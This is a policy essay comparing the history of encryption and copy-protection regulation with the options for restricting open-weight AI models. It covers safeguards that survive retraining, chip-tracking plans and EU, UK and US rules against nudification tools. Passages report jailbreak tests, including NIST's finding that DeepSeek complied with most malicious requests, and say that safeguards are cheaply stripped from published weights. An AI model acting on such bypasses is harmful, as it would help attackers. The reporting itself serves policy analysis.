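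After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption, but neither the Bush administration nor anyone else in Congress joined him, and he gave up within weeks. In this case a disaster did not lead to a ban, but there was no evidence that encryption had played a part in the attacks. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen after an attack in which the killers had relied on an open AI model.

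### Two laws that widened

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994, or CALEA, required telephone companies to design their networks so that the police could carry out wiretaps. It exempted "information services", and the House report on the bill named internet service providers among the exempt businesses. Ten years later, as calls began to move to the internet, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to extend the law.

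In 2005 the FCC agreed to extend CALEA, without a vote in Congress, to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary telephones. It relied on a clause that let it treat a company as a telephone carrier if the company's service replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. Universities and others sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision two to one in 2006.

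This is an example of a narrow rule that widened because technology had opened a gap in it. The extension brought in companies that Congress had deliberately left out, though supporters could fairly say that the rule had not widened, because police could tap the same conversations as before.

The law still requires a carrier to decrypt a message only if the carrier provided the encryption and has the information needed to undo it. From 2010 the FBI complained that it was "going dark" and sought wider powers over online services, but Congress did not grant them. The wiretap systems proved to have the weakness that Abelson and colleagues had warned about. In 2024 Chinese hackers broke into several American telephone companies and reportedly reached the systems that carriers use for court-ordered taps. A US cybersecurity agency then advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging,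 in which only the people in a conversation hold the keys.

Copy protection law came to restrict the publication of code. Copying a film without permission was already illegal when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998. The act also banned breaking the digital locks on films and music, and distributing tools for breaking them. In 1999 the Norwegian teenager Jon Johansen and others released DeCSS, a short program that unlocked DVDs. Film studios sued the hacker magazine *2600* for posting it, and in 2000 a federal judge in New York ordered the magazine to remove the program and stop linking to other sites that had it.

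The appeals court upheld the order in 2001. It agreed that computer code is speech, but thought the government could restrict the code's function of unlocking DVDs as long as it was not trying to suppress an idea. This ruling is consistent with Bernstein's case because the export rules made people ask officials for permission before publishing, while the copyright law required no permission and was applied afterwards by a court to one kind of tool. The same difference would matter for AI, where a law could require a licence for all capable models or punish people for distributing software made to produce illegal images.

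DeCSS is a weaker example of a slippery slope than it looks, because the law banned such tools from the start and the court only applied it. The law's effect on competition deserves more attention. A group set up by film studios and electronics companies licensed the code that DVD players needed to unlock discs. Because the law banned unlicensed tools, the group could in practice decide who could build a player. Some people wanted DeCSS because there was no licensed player for Linux, a free operating system.

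The order also did little to stop DeCSS, which other sites went on hosting. On an enforcement need slope, the next step would have been a rule on computers themselves. Senator Fritz Hollings proposed one in 2002, in a bill to require approved copy protection in almost every device that could play or copy digital media. Technology companies opposed the bill, and it never came to a vote. The FCC then adopted a narrower rule for devices that received digital television, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2005 because Congress had not given the agency that power. The copyright law has since become somewhat looser, because every three years the Librarian of Congress can exempt some uses, and has exempted unlocking mobile phones and repairing devices.

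### Encrypted services in late 2026

A 2016 law lets the British government issue a secret "technical capability notice" ordering a company to keep the ability to hand over its users' data. Apple offered an optional feature that encrypted most iCloud data with keys held only on the user's devices. In early 2025 newspapers reported that Apple had received a notice, and Apple withdrew the feature in Britain. Tulsi Gabbard, then US Director of National Intelligence, said in August that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. In October the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a new order in September.

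On 19 November 2026, the Investigatory Powers Tribunal ruled in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026) that the government could no longer refuse to say whether it had given Apple an encryption notice, and stated that it had done so. The tribunal has not decided whether the notice is lawful. Apple's first claim ended after a change of circumstances, and it brought a second in July 2026. The full hearing should take place in the first half of 2027 (Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). A government spokesperson told Martin that the notice simply required Apple to keep helping the police as it had for years.

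An order to Apple took a security feature away from everyone in Britain, although no British law bans strong encryption. People there can still encrypt files with free software before uploading them. The order applied to Apple because Apple runs the service, much as the US Commerce Department's June 2026 order applied to Anthropic's closed models.

Since 2021, a temporary European Union rule has let messaging companies scan for child sexual abuse material if they choose to. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would let authorities order companies to scan, including on encrypted services. Critics call the proposal Chat Control. The EU extended the temporary rule in 2024, and again in July 2026 until 3 April 2028. That rule still doesn't apply to end-to-end encrypted messages.

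By late November 2026, negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law as well, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), from the digital rights site anoni.net. They were still arguing about other messages. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to look for new images and for adults grooming children, as well as for images already in police databases. The European Parliament wanted scanning only for known images, only of particular users, and only with prior approval. *歐盟 Chat Control 協商裡的加密與自願掃描範圍* (2026), from the site's Chinese edition, summarizes the German diplomatic cable that describes these positions. The governments' ambassadors were due to discuss a mandate on 2 December, and the next talks are set for 8 December. Breyer (2026), who campaigns against the plan, reports in *EU Governments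 to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists have signed a letter opposing it.

This case is still open, but so far lawmakers have extended the temporary rule without widening its scope. The broader proposal has lost its most far-reaching part, largely because Parliament would not discuss scanning unless encrypted messages were protected.

Disputes over virtual private networks (VPNs) fit the enforcement need slope more closely. A VPN sends a person's internet traffic through a server elsewhere, so websites can't tell where the person is. When Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025, VPN apps rose to the top of the download charts. In January 2026 the House of Lords voted to stop companies from offering VPNs to children. Ministers preferred to consult first, and in March they asked the public whether to limit children's use of VPNs.

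American states have also responded to VPNs. A 2026 Utah law makes pornography sites responsible for checking the age of people in the state even if they hide their location with a VPN, and restricts sites from telling them how to do so. Wisconsin legislators considered making such sites block VPN users, but dropped the idea in February 2026 after objections. None of these measures stops adults from using a VPN, but they show legislators moving from a rule about content to the general-purpose tool people use to evade it. In Britain, this happened within about a year of the first evasion.

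### The five questions

The table applies the five questions to the four older or better documented cases.

| Question | US encryption exports | CALEA | Copy protection | British order to Apple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was there a visible enforcement gap? | Yes: free downloads and foreign products | Yes: calls moved to the internet | Yes: unlocking tools spread online | Some: Apple could not read certain accounts |
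| Would a broader rule close it? | Partly: old and foreign products would remain | Mostly: providers are easy to find | Partly: people could keep older devices | Partly: users can encrypt files themselves |
| Did a pivotal group prefer a broader rule to a leaky one? | No: 35 of 51 committee members voted against it | Nobody voted | No sign of one | Nobody voted |
| Was there a barrier or organized opposition? | Strong: industry, campaigners, courts | Weak: universities sued and lost | Mixed: studios won on DeCSS, device makers won on mandates | Some: Apple, campaigners, the US government |
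| Was extension easier than repeal? | No: a ban needed Congress, but relaxation did not | Yes: the FCC could reinterpret the law | No: a device mandate needed Congress | Yes: officials can issue notices in secret |

All four cases had an enforcement gap, so the gap can't explain why only some of the rules widened. The answer to the fifth question explains the difference better. CALEA widened, and the British power reached a new kind of data, because officials could act without a vote. In the US encryption and copy protection cases, the broader rule needed approval from Congress, and companies that would have had to redesign their products helped block it there. Firearms law in Britain and Canada also widened through official discretion.

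Discretion can also help people who want less restriction. The Clinton administration dropped the encryption limits in 2000 by rewriting a regulation, when no bill had enough support to override the president's veto. An AI law that left the details to an agency could likewise become stricter or looser quickly, depending on who lobbied the agency and who won the last election.

### How far encryption resembles open models

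Model weights are files that people can copy as easily as PGP. If a country bans its own companies from publishing weights, foreign developers will take their place, as American encryption firms feared would happen to them in the 1990s. Chinese companies already publish capable open models. With both encryption and AI, companies whose business depends on the technology have joined civil liberties groups in opposing security officials. The companies most affected also have customers worldwide, so one country's rule can change what people get elsewhere.

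Unlike PGP, which one programmer could write, a leading AI model takes thousands of scarce chips to train. A government that wanted to control the most capable models could therefore identify nearly all the developers before they published anything, which was never possible with encryption. Once a developer has published the weights, the government loses most of that advantage.

Encryption and AI models also age differently. A 128-bit key is strong enough for almost any purpose, so a foreign program that uses one well is as good as the best American product. A copy of such a program from 2000 can still protect a message today. AI models go out of date within a year or two, so a ban on publishing new ones would have more effect than a ban on encryption. The people who rely on open models would also lose more.

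Encryption is also mainly defensive. It protects bank transfers, medical records and government secrets, and a spare key for the police makes all of them less safe. That gave opponents of such keys in the 1990s a security argument as strong as the FBI's. In 1996 a National Research Council panel, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. Open models also have defensive uses, such as finding flaws in software before attackers do. But testing a model for dangerous capabilities before release doesn't weaken it for honest users the way a spare key weakens encryption.

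Encryption and advanced AI also pose different dangers. A criminal who encrypts messages still has to commit the crime by other means, and the police can look for other evidence. The main fear about advanced AI is that a model could supply something the criminal lacks, such as the knowledge to make a pathogen. If that fear is justified, some of the legislators who refused to ban strong encryption in 1997 might reasonably have voted to stop the release of a particular model. If it isn't, open models look much more like encryption, and the experience of the 1990s suggests that their defenders have a good chance of winning in Congress, but less chance against an agency that can act alone.

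## What enforcing limits on open models would take

How much control a government needs over open models depends partly on how hard their safeguards are to remove. Anyone can cheaply remove the usual safeguards from a model whose weights are published. If this were true of all safeguards, a rule against dangerous open models could work only by keeping their weights private. Since 2025, researchers have had some success with safeguards that are harder to remove, mainly ones that limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons.

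### Safeguards that survive retraining

Developers usually train a model on a huge collection of text and then teach it to refuse dangerous requests. The model keeps the dangerous knowledge, so outsiders can recover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed dangerous material from the text before training. A simple program flagged every document containing at least two terms from a list of suspicious biology words, and a small AI classifier could then pick out the harmless ones to keep. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing that training needed. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, about one in twelve of all documents.

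Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights each, some of them on filtered data, and tested them on biology that is harmless in itself but related to bioweapons. The filtered models did badly on these questions but about as well as an unfiltered model on other subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering still gave substantial protection after 10,000 training steps (rounds of small adjustments to the weights) on about 300 million word fragments of relevant text. In earlier work, several hundred steps or fewer were enough to defeat safeguards added after training.

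The researchers stopped at 10,000 training steps, which took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. A group with more money could keep going if it had the dangerous texts to train on. The models were also about a hundred times smaller than a leading open model such as DeepSeek's R1, and the test covered factual knowledge, which is only part of what it takes to make a weapon.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using dangerous information that someone gives it. A second safeguard, added after training, helped, but no combination the researchers tried withstood every attack. They point out that a person who can already find the information may not gain much from the model. Filtering probably also works best when the missing material is rare. Leaving nude pictures out of an image generator's training data, for example, would be easy to reverse because such pictures are so common.

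Stella Biderman, one of the researchers, complained in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) that AI companies could afford this kind of work but keep their training secret. OpenAI did say it had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for the open-weight model it released that year.

Filtering a subject out of a model's training data withholds that knowledge from everyone, including a laboratory that needs virology to make vaccines. The software company AE Studio worked with Anthropic on a way around this, described in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026). They gave a model an extra group of neurons for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised kind of computer code. When the model trained on virology text, its virology neurons did most of the learning. Deleting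 those neurons removed the knowledge about as well as leaving the text out of training. Because a developer can keep or delete each group, one training run gives 16 possible versions of the model. The deleted knowledge was about as hard to restore as filtered knowledge, whereas an "unlearning" method applied to a finished model was easy to reverse.

A company could therefore sell the complete model to vetted customers and publish the weights of a version without the risky parts. In a July 2026 post for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned this research as a promising way to make open models safer. But the largest model in the experiments had only 5 billion weights, and the researchers measured how well it predicted text, not whether it could do dangerous work. Larger models also knew more about the deleted subjects than smaller ones, although they fell further behind a complete model of the same size.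 Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that some dangerous skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. Cybersecurity may be one of these, since finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as fixing it.

Developers have to apply both methods while training the model, and some take less care than others. In September 2025, the federal standards agency NIST published tests of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, the company's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested. The tests used the models as their developers released them, so the results are better evidence about casual misuse than about misuse by people who alter the weights.

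A US law could require American companies, but not Chinese ones, to filter their data. Amodei accepts that the safety tests he supports would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, because AI-designed biological weapons threaten it too.

### Where else a rule could act

A government can also leave the weights alone and regulate the businesses and people around them.

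| Enforcement point | What a rule there could catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites | Models that people openly post for illegal uses, and casual downloads | Copies on other sites, file-sharing networks and private disks |
| App stores | Phone apps that offer a forbidden use to people with no technical skill | Websites, and software that users install themselves |
| Payment services | Businesses that sell forbidden images or services | Free tools, and sellers who take cryptocurrency |
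| Cloud providers | Customers who rent computers to run or retrain large models | Home machines, foreign providers, and customers who hide their purpose |
| Users | People whom victims or the police can identify | Anonymous users, and anyone whom punishment doesn't deter |
| Chips | The training of large new models | Use of models that are already public, and cheap retraining |

Hosting sites, app stores and payment services are easy to find and have a lot to lose, so they often respond to pressure without a court order. They can also go further than the law requires. In July 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the game shop Itch.io hid all its adult games from its search pages, including legal ones.

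Cloud providers matter most for the largest models. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, far too many to fit in an ordinary home computer's memory, so most people who use it depend on somebody else's machines. But OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b to fit on a single data-centre chip, and smaller open models run on laptops. To enforce a rule about models, a provider would also have to learn something about what its customers were running, and many customers rent computers to keep their data private.

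Some rules would mostly restrict people who pose little threat. Amodei thinks a ban on American companies using Chinese open models would do nothing about cyberattacks or bioweapons, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, similarly argues that limits on access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

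Most people who make fake nudes have no special skill, so controls on hosts, app stores and payments would stop many of them. But a competent group that wanted a model able to design a pathogen could get around every measure in the table once the weights were public. Pressure for a broader rule is therefore more likely to come from fear of mass death than from concern about fake images, unless the public expects a content rule to stop every offender.

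### Tracking the chips

Regulating chips would let governments act before a dangerous model exists. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the computing used to train the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, and that the data centres supplying it are large enough for inspectors to detect. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by researchers at Oxford, concludes that governments could check compliance with many possible AI agreements without speculative new technology.

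The two most detailed plans of this kind aim to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task. They are much stricter than a rule about fake images or bioweapons would need to be, so they give a rough upper limit on what enforcement could involve.

Kokotajlo, who once suggested a single United Nations project for advanced AI, now leads a nonprofit group of forecasters. In July 2026 they published "Plan A", a recommendation in the form of a scenario, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Neither government trusts the other, so each inspects the other's computing. Chip factories may sell only to licensed customers, and investigators use sales records to trace the chips already in use, according to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* in Astral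 Codex Ten. The forecasters estimate that this would find 98.5 per cent of those chips, which the owners then move to data centres that both governments audit. The plan assumes that a secret project using the hidden 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to become decisive, but in *Additional Research for Plan A* the forecasters acknowledge substantial uncertainty about secret projects.

Plan A includes an open-weight ban. After 2030 the two governments would stop large companies from training new open models, though nobody would search for copies of old ones. The weights of new models would stay in secure data centres. Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to Plan A, data centres that serve the public could run only approved models. Most ordinary uses of models slightly behind the best could still be private, with no record kept.

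In exchange, companies would have to publish nearly all their research, so that any rival with enough chips could build a comparable model. The forecasters expect this to leave about ten companies, in three to six countries, each with at least a quarter of the leader's computing power in 2035. That would spread power more widely than a race with one winner, but governments would still decide who could train capable AI.

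Plan A would not restrict today's phones and laptops. The forecasters calculate that training one leading model would require linking 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers, which nobody could do in secret. If manufacturers were on course to make about twice as many consumer devices as now, the forecasters suggest capping production with tradable permits or redesigning the chips so that they can't train AI.

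*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would go further. It is a draft treaty from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, and it would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would ban training any model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations (individual calculations). Training above 10<sup>22</sup> operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could examine the code and data, while smaller projects would need no permission. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations and gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, so the treaty would have prohibited training either.

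To enforce this, the treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips to keep it at a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any hobbyists. Those 16 chips would take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and would probably find one of 10,000, but might find it quite difficult to detect one of fewer than 100.

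They also accept that nobody could stop people from using models whose weights are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and had published the weights of many of them. The treaty would only forbid retraining these models with more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations, a limit too high to protect their safeguards. The 17-hour test by O'Brien and colleagues, an unusually long attempt, needed roughly 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about a thousandth of that limit. Even this treaty would leave the enforcement gap open for every model published before it took effect.

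The draft also allows the rules to tighten without a new treaty. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could lower the thresholds at once, but the change would expire after 30 days unless the treaty's governing council, initially the United States and China, approved it. The draft's commentary suggests that the limit of 16 chips may have to drop to 8.

Scher and colleagues recommend reaching the full agreement in stages, starting with transparency measures, because governments aren't yet willing to do more. Opponents of transparency laws can quote this as evidence that some supporters see these laws as a first step. But Scher and colleagues expect the later stages to come from leaders taking the danger more seriously, and trouble enforcing a transparency law wouldn't by itself cause that.

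### The dispute over chip control

Supporters of chip control often compare AI chips to uranium, which governments already track. Critics reply that large quantities of uranium have only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and that inspectors can monitor the fuel without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many ordinary uses. The critics know of no way to detect only the dangerous ones while keeping the rest private, so they argue that strict control would intrude on everyone. They also warn that whoever ran the system could use its enormous power to make an authoritarian government permanent, which they consider especially dangerous while many democracies are weakening. They can accept some export controls and checks on chip buyers, but they want the risk of tyranny weighed against the risk of an AI catastrophe.

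Alexander, who helped write Plan A, answers this kind of criticism in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He compares chips to controlled medicines such as Xanax. The factories and pharmacies that handle Xanax must register and be inspected, yet a month's supply costs $14, and the rules annoy doctors and patients without creating a police state. Chip factories are fewer and larger, so they should be easier to regulate. Alexander guesses that Plan A would move the chip industry from about average to the 95th percentile of American industries for regulatory annoyance. He adds that the US government imposed extensive checks on some chip buyers in January 2026, and that the people who call Plan A dystopian hardly noticed.

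The medicine comparison doesn't fully answer the critics, because inspectors can check a pharmacy by counting its pills but can't tell what chips are doing by counting them. Scher and colleagues give a better answer by pointing out that training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running one does, so inspectors could make a data centre use slow connections without ever reading its customers' work.

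This protects privacy only while running a model is fairly safe. Scher and colleagues warn that if a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would also have to control its use, with more invasive methods. In August 2025 they thought existing models were probably not capable enough to pose this problem, but models have improved a great deal since then.

Whether governments would ever need to control home computers depends mostly on how much computing dangerous training comes to require. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train today would take about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>. That is below the treaty's threshold for monitoring, and 16 H100s could do it in three days. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments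 could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to do so. They propose restricting research that makes training more efficient, including publishing and teaching it, which would spare home users but limit researchers' freedom to speak. Governments would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers, and the paper estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research.

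Plan A would instead make companies publish their methods, which would also help secret projects. The forecasters think poor regulation is the greater danger, and that public research would help outsiders catch regulators' mistakes. But Alexander concedes that the agreement can't work once people can train dangerous AI on the hardware of an ordinary university, and that preventing this completely "could require authoritarian-seeming interventions". The plan therefore tries to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two. Alexander says that inspecting factories and data centres may be enough if training stays expensive for that long. If it gets cheap sooner, governments would have to choose between giving up control and extending it to ordinary people's computers, as the critics fear.

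Regulators will have reasons both to raise and to lower a compute threshold. Epoch AI, a research group, projects that the number of models above any fixed threshold will grow quickly, so regulators will have to cover many more models or raise the threshold. But as training becomes more efficient, models below the threshold can do what only larger models could do before, which is a reason to lower it. If regulators leave the threshold unchanged, the rule will cover more developers each year without anyone deciding to widen it, and may still miss dangerous models.

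Other parts of the dispute have little to do with the price of training. A government could abuse its control over data centres even if nobody else could afford to build one. The case for banning new open models depends more on what people could do with them and on whether safeguards like those of O'Brien and colleagues can be made to last.

Alexander calls the ban "a genuine cost to freedom", though he wonders whether any company would still give away models in 2030 if they cost $10 billion to train. He also worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban, which concentrates power, but drop the duty to publish research, which is meant to spread it.

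Alexander expects a ban on open models even without Plan A, and thinks the trigger is as likely to be children making fake images of their classmates as fear of hacking. Opponents of content rules make a very similar prediction, but he gives no evidence for his.

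## Rules on AI content and their effect on open models

Alexander guessed that fake sexual images could lead to a ban on open models. Governments have been writing rules about such images for several years, and most of those rules don't affect open models. The ones that do usually hold someone other than the image's creator responsible, such as the developer of the model or the site that hosts it.

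### The European ban on "nudification"

On 2 December 2026 a European Union ban took effect on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or that make child sexual abuse material. The ban followed a scandal at the turn of the year, when users of the social network X got its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. According to IAPP's *MEPs press European Commission for clarity on legality of deepfake apps*, more than 50 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission whether existing EU law already banned such apps. The Commission opened an investigation into X.

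Legislators then added the ban to a package meant mainly to lighten the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) describes the ban as one of the package's most widely supported measures. The package also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, so the EU tightened its rule on one kind of content while relaxing much of the rest of the Act.

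The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bars companies and developers from offering an AI system intended to make the forbidden material. It also bars them from offering a general system that, without significant technical modification, makes such material as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct misuse.

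If someone publishes a general image generator with a program for running it and no safeguards, the ban covers that release because anyone can upload a photograph of a neighbour and ask for a nude. The AI Act exempts many systems released under open-source licences, but not those it prohibits.

A developer who uploads only the weights has a better defence. Under the AI Act, a model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, the Swedish digital-rights writer Henrik Alexandersson (2026) thinks it isn't obvious that sharing bare weights breaks the ban. He is sure that sharing an add-on file made for undressing people breaks it. But such a file isn't a complete system either, so a court would have to decide that too.

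Most developers of general models do include safeguards, and for them the dispute will be about the phrase "significant technical modification". The preamble to the regulation lists acceptable measures, from cleaning the training data to filtering the output. These are adequate if they match the state of the art and sufficiently reduce the likelihood of forbidden images, even when people try to bypass them without significant technical modification. Deleting the line of code that calls a filter takes seconds. If regulators consider that a significant modification, almost any published model with a filter will pass. Otherwise, developers will have to build the safeguard into the weights, and the work on filtered training data in the previous section suggests this is unlikely to last for something as common as nudity.

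The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and will take comments until 8 January 2027.

After release, a developer has to correct misuse only as far as is reasonable given how they distributed the system, and the preamble gives open-source releases as an example. A developer who cannot recall a published model therefore has a good argument that the law doesn't require it. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a campaign group that supported a ban, warned in April that it could restrict open-source AI more than intended, and wanted it to apply only to systems without adequate safeguards. The final wording addresses much of this concern, although a preamble guides interpretation and does not bind courts as an article does.

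Users are liable if they use a system to make the forbidden images. Alexandersson writes that a person who does this on a home computer breaks the AI Act directly. That seems wrong, because the Act excludes people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. National criminal law has to deal with them, and Alexandersson accepts that it usually does in practice.

Companies that break the AI Act's new ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that for small and medium-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €200,000 would face a fine of at most €14,000, so the ban is less likely to drive out small developers than one might expect from the €35 million figure.

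### What escaped on the first day

For *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) checked the ten most visited undressing sites on the morning the ban began and found nine still accessible in Germany and Italy. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, about a sixth of their worldwide total. Their main precaution was to ask users to confirm that they had consent.

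He and a colleague also uploaded a realistic picture of a person who does not exist. None of the ten sites refused it on content grounds, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. Because the person was invented, the images were not illegal in themselves, and the test can't prove that the sites would have accepted every real photograph. It does suggest that the sites did little to check the images they received. It is also unclear how a site could verify consent, as The Star's *EU moves to ban AI that creates nonconsensual sexual images* (2026) noted when the ban was still a proposal.

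At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Opponents of content rules predict this enforcement gap. But the sites also depended on large companies such as Cloudflare and Google, and one of them had links to a platform that advertised on Meta. Regulators can pressure all of these companies without restricting the model. On the ban's first day, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services (*EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*).

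### Pressure on Hugging Face

Hugging Face stores model files and also hosts "Spaces", which let people use a model in a web browser without downloading it. In July 2026 the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested the models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces with an undisguised request to make a woman in an AI-generated photograph topless. Seven of the nine models did so. In a wider audit, only 3 per cent of Spaces showed any sign of checking their output.

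AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) also describes Spaces that the researchers set up themselves to see what people would ask for. Of the requests they monitored, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those, or about three in five of all requests, sought to undress or sexualize a person. Mainstream services such as ChatGPT refuse these requests, so people who want such images presumably go to services that don't. The figures are good evidence of what an unmoderated image editor attracts, but not of what most people do with open models.

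*Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) presents the findings as evidence that a ban on apps would miss the tools behind them. Politicians reacted within days. France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content (Clubic, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, 2026). Margaret Hassan, the senior Democrat on the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, asked Hugging Face how many tools it had removed, and about its reported statement that it was technically unable to filter requests or scan images across the whole platform (Joint Economic Committee, 2026).

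A week after its audit, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. That weakens the company's technical objection, at least for tools that run on its own site.

None of these people asked Hugging Face to stop hosting open models. But moderating Spaces would not stop people from downloading them. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate particular people, most of them on the site Civitai. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times, and 96 per cent of the variants depicted women. Making one took as few as 20 pictures of the person and about 15 minutes on a powerful graphics card.

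Civitai banned models of real people in 2025 because payment companies pressured it. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that users then uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face. When one host bans such models, users move them to another, which then faces demands to remove them too. So far these demands have concerned models of named people and tools for digitally undressing them. The general models that these variants modify are still available on the same sites.

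### Britain: making the tool a crime

Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "CSA image-generator", with a sentence of up to five years. The term covers any program or electronic file made or adapted for creating child sexual abuse images. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, and the Lords were still considering it at the start of 2026.

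Because the offence includes possession, the police could charge someone for keeping a specially trained model on a disk even if they found no images. The offence therefore covers offline copies, which a rule about apps would miss. It doesn't cover the ordinary open model the offender started with, since nobody made that model to produce abuse images. A prosecutor would have to prove what a file was made or adapted for. That is easy when a model's training data consists of abuse images, and harder when the file is a general model for adult pornography that also responds to requests about children.

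Under the British rules, making a child sexual abuse image is a crime whatever the motive, so developers could not lawfully test whether a model would produce one. In November 2025 ministers proposed letting approved bodies, including AI companies and child protection charities, carry out these tests. The EU regulation similarly leaves room for lawful testing. Without such an exception, a content rule could stop careful developers from finding the problem and have no effect on those who would not have tested anyway.

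In January 2026, after the Grok scandal, the British Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, announced that the government would use the same bill to ban tools designed to undress adults in images. The offence grew from images of children to images of anyone within a year of its introduction. It still covered only tools designed for the abuse, not tools that merely could be used for it.

### The United States: from images to their suppliers

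The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of a person without consent, including AI-made ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. It doesn't regulate image generators. A model trained to imitate someone produces an image of that person only when somebody runs it, so the Act would not cover the 5,000 models moved from Civitai.

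Critics of the act, including EFF, worried more about its effect on platforms than on models. They expected companies to delete lawful pictures to meet the deadline, and they worried about encrypted services, which can't see what their users send. The next federal proposal, the DEFIANCE Act, also focused on individuals. The Senate passed it in January 2026, and it would let victims sue people who make or share sexual deepfakes.

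States have gone further in regulating the tools themselves. A 2025 Tennessee law makes it a felony to possess or distribute software specifically designed to create AI-made child sexual abuse material, much like the British offence. California's AB 621, also from 2025, targets services whose main purpose is making sexual deepfakes. It also makes companies liable if they keep supplying such a service after a prosecutor has sent them evidence of what it does. A web host or payment firm can be liable, but only for a particular customer that it knows about.

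A Minnesota bill introduced the same year had no such limit. It would have required anyone who owned or controlled a website, application or program to prevent people in the state from using it to undress someone in a picture, with penalties of up to $500,000. A company that runs a website can block such requests, but the publisher of a downloadable program can't block them on other people's computers, and would have had to withdraw the program or risk penalties if anyone in Minnesota misused it. Two legal scholars told the Associated Press that the bill was too broad to survive in court.

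The Minnesota wording shows that a content rule can easily become an open-weight ban for one class of models. Its sponsors wanted to stop undressing apps and showed no particular interest in open models, but they wrote the duty for a company that controls its product after release. Slater found that many AI proposals assume this kind of control.

### California's watermark bills

A watermark is a signal hidden in a picture, recording or text that software can detect later. A company that runs its own image generator can add one to everything the generator makes. Watermarking is harder to enforce with an open model. For example, the first public release of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open image model, came with a program that added a watermark, but users could edit the code to remove that step.

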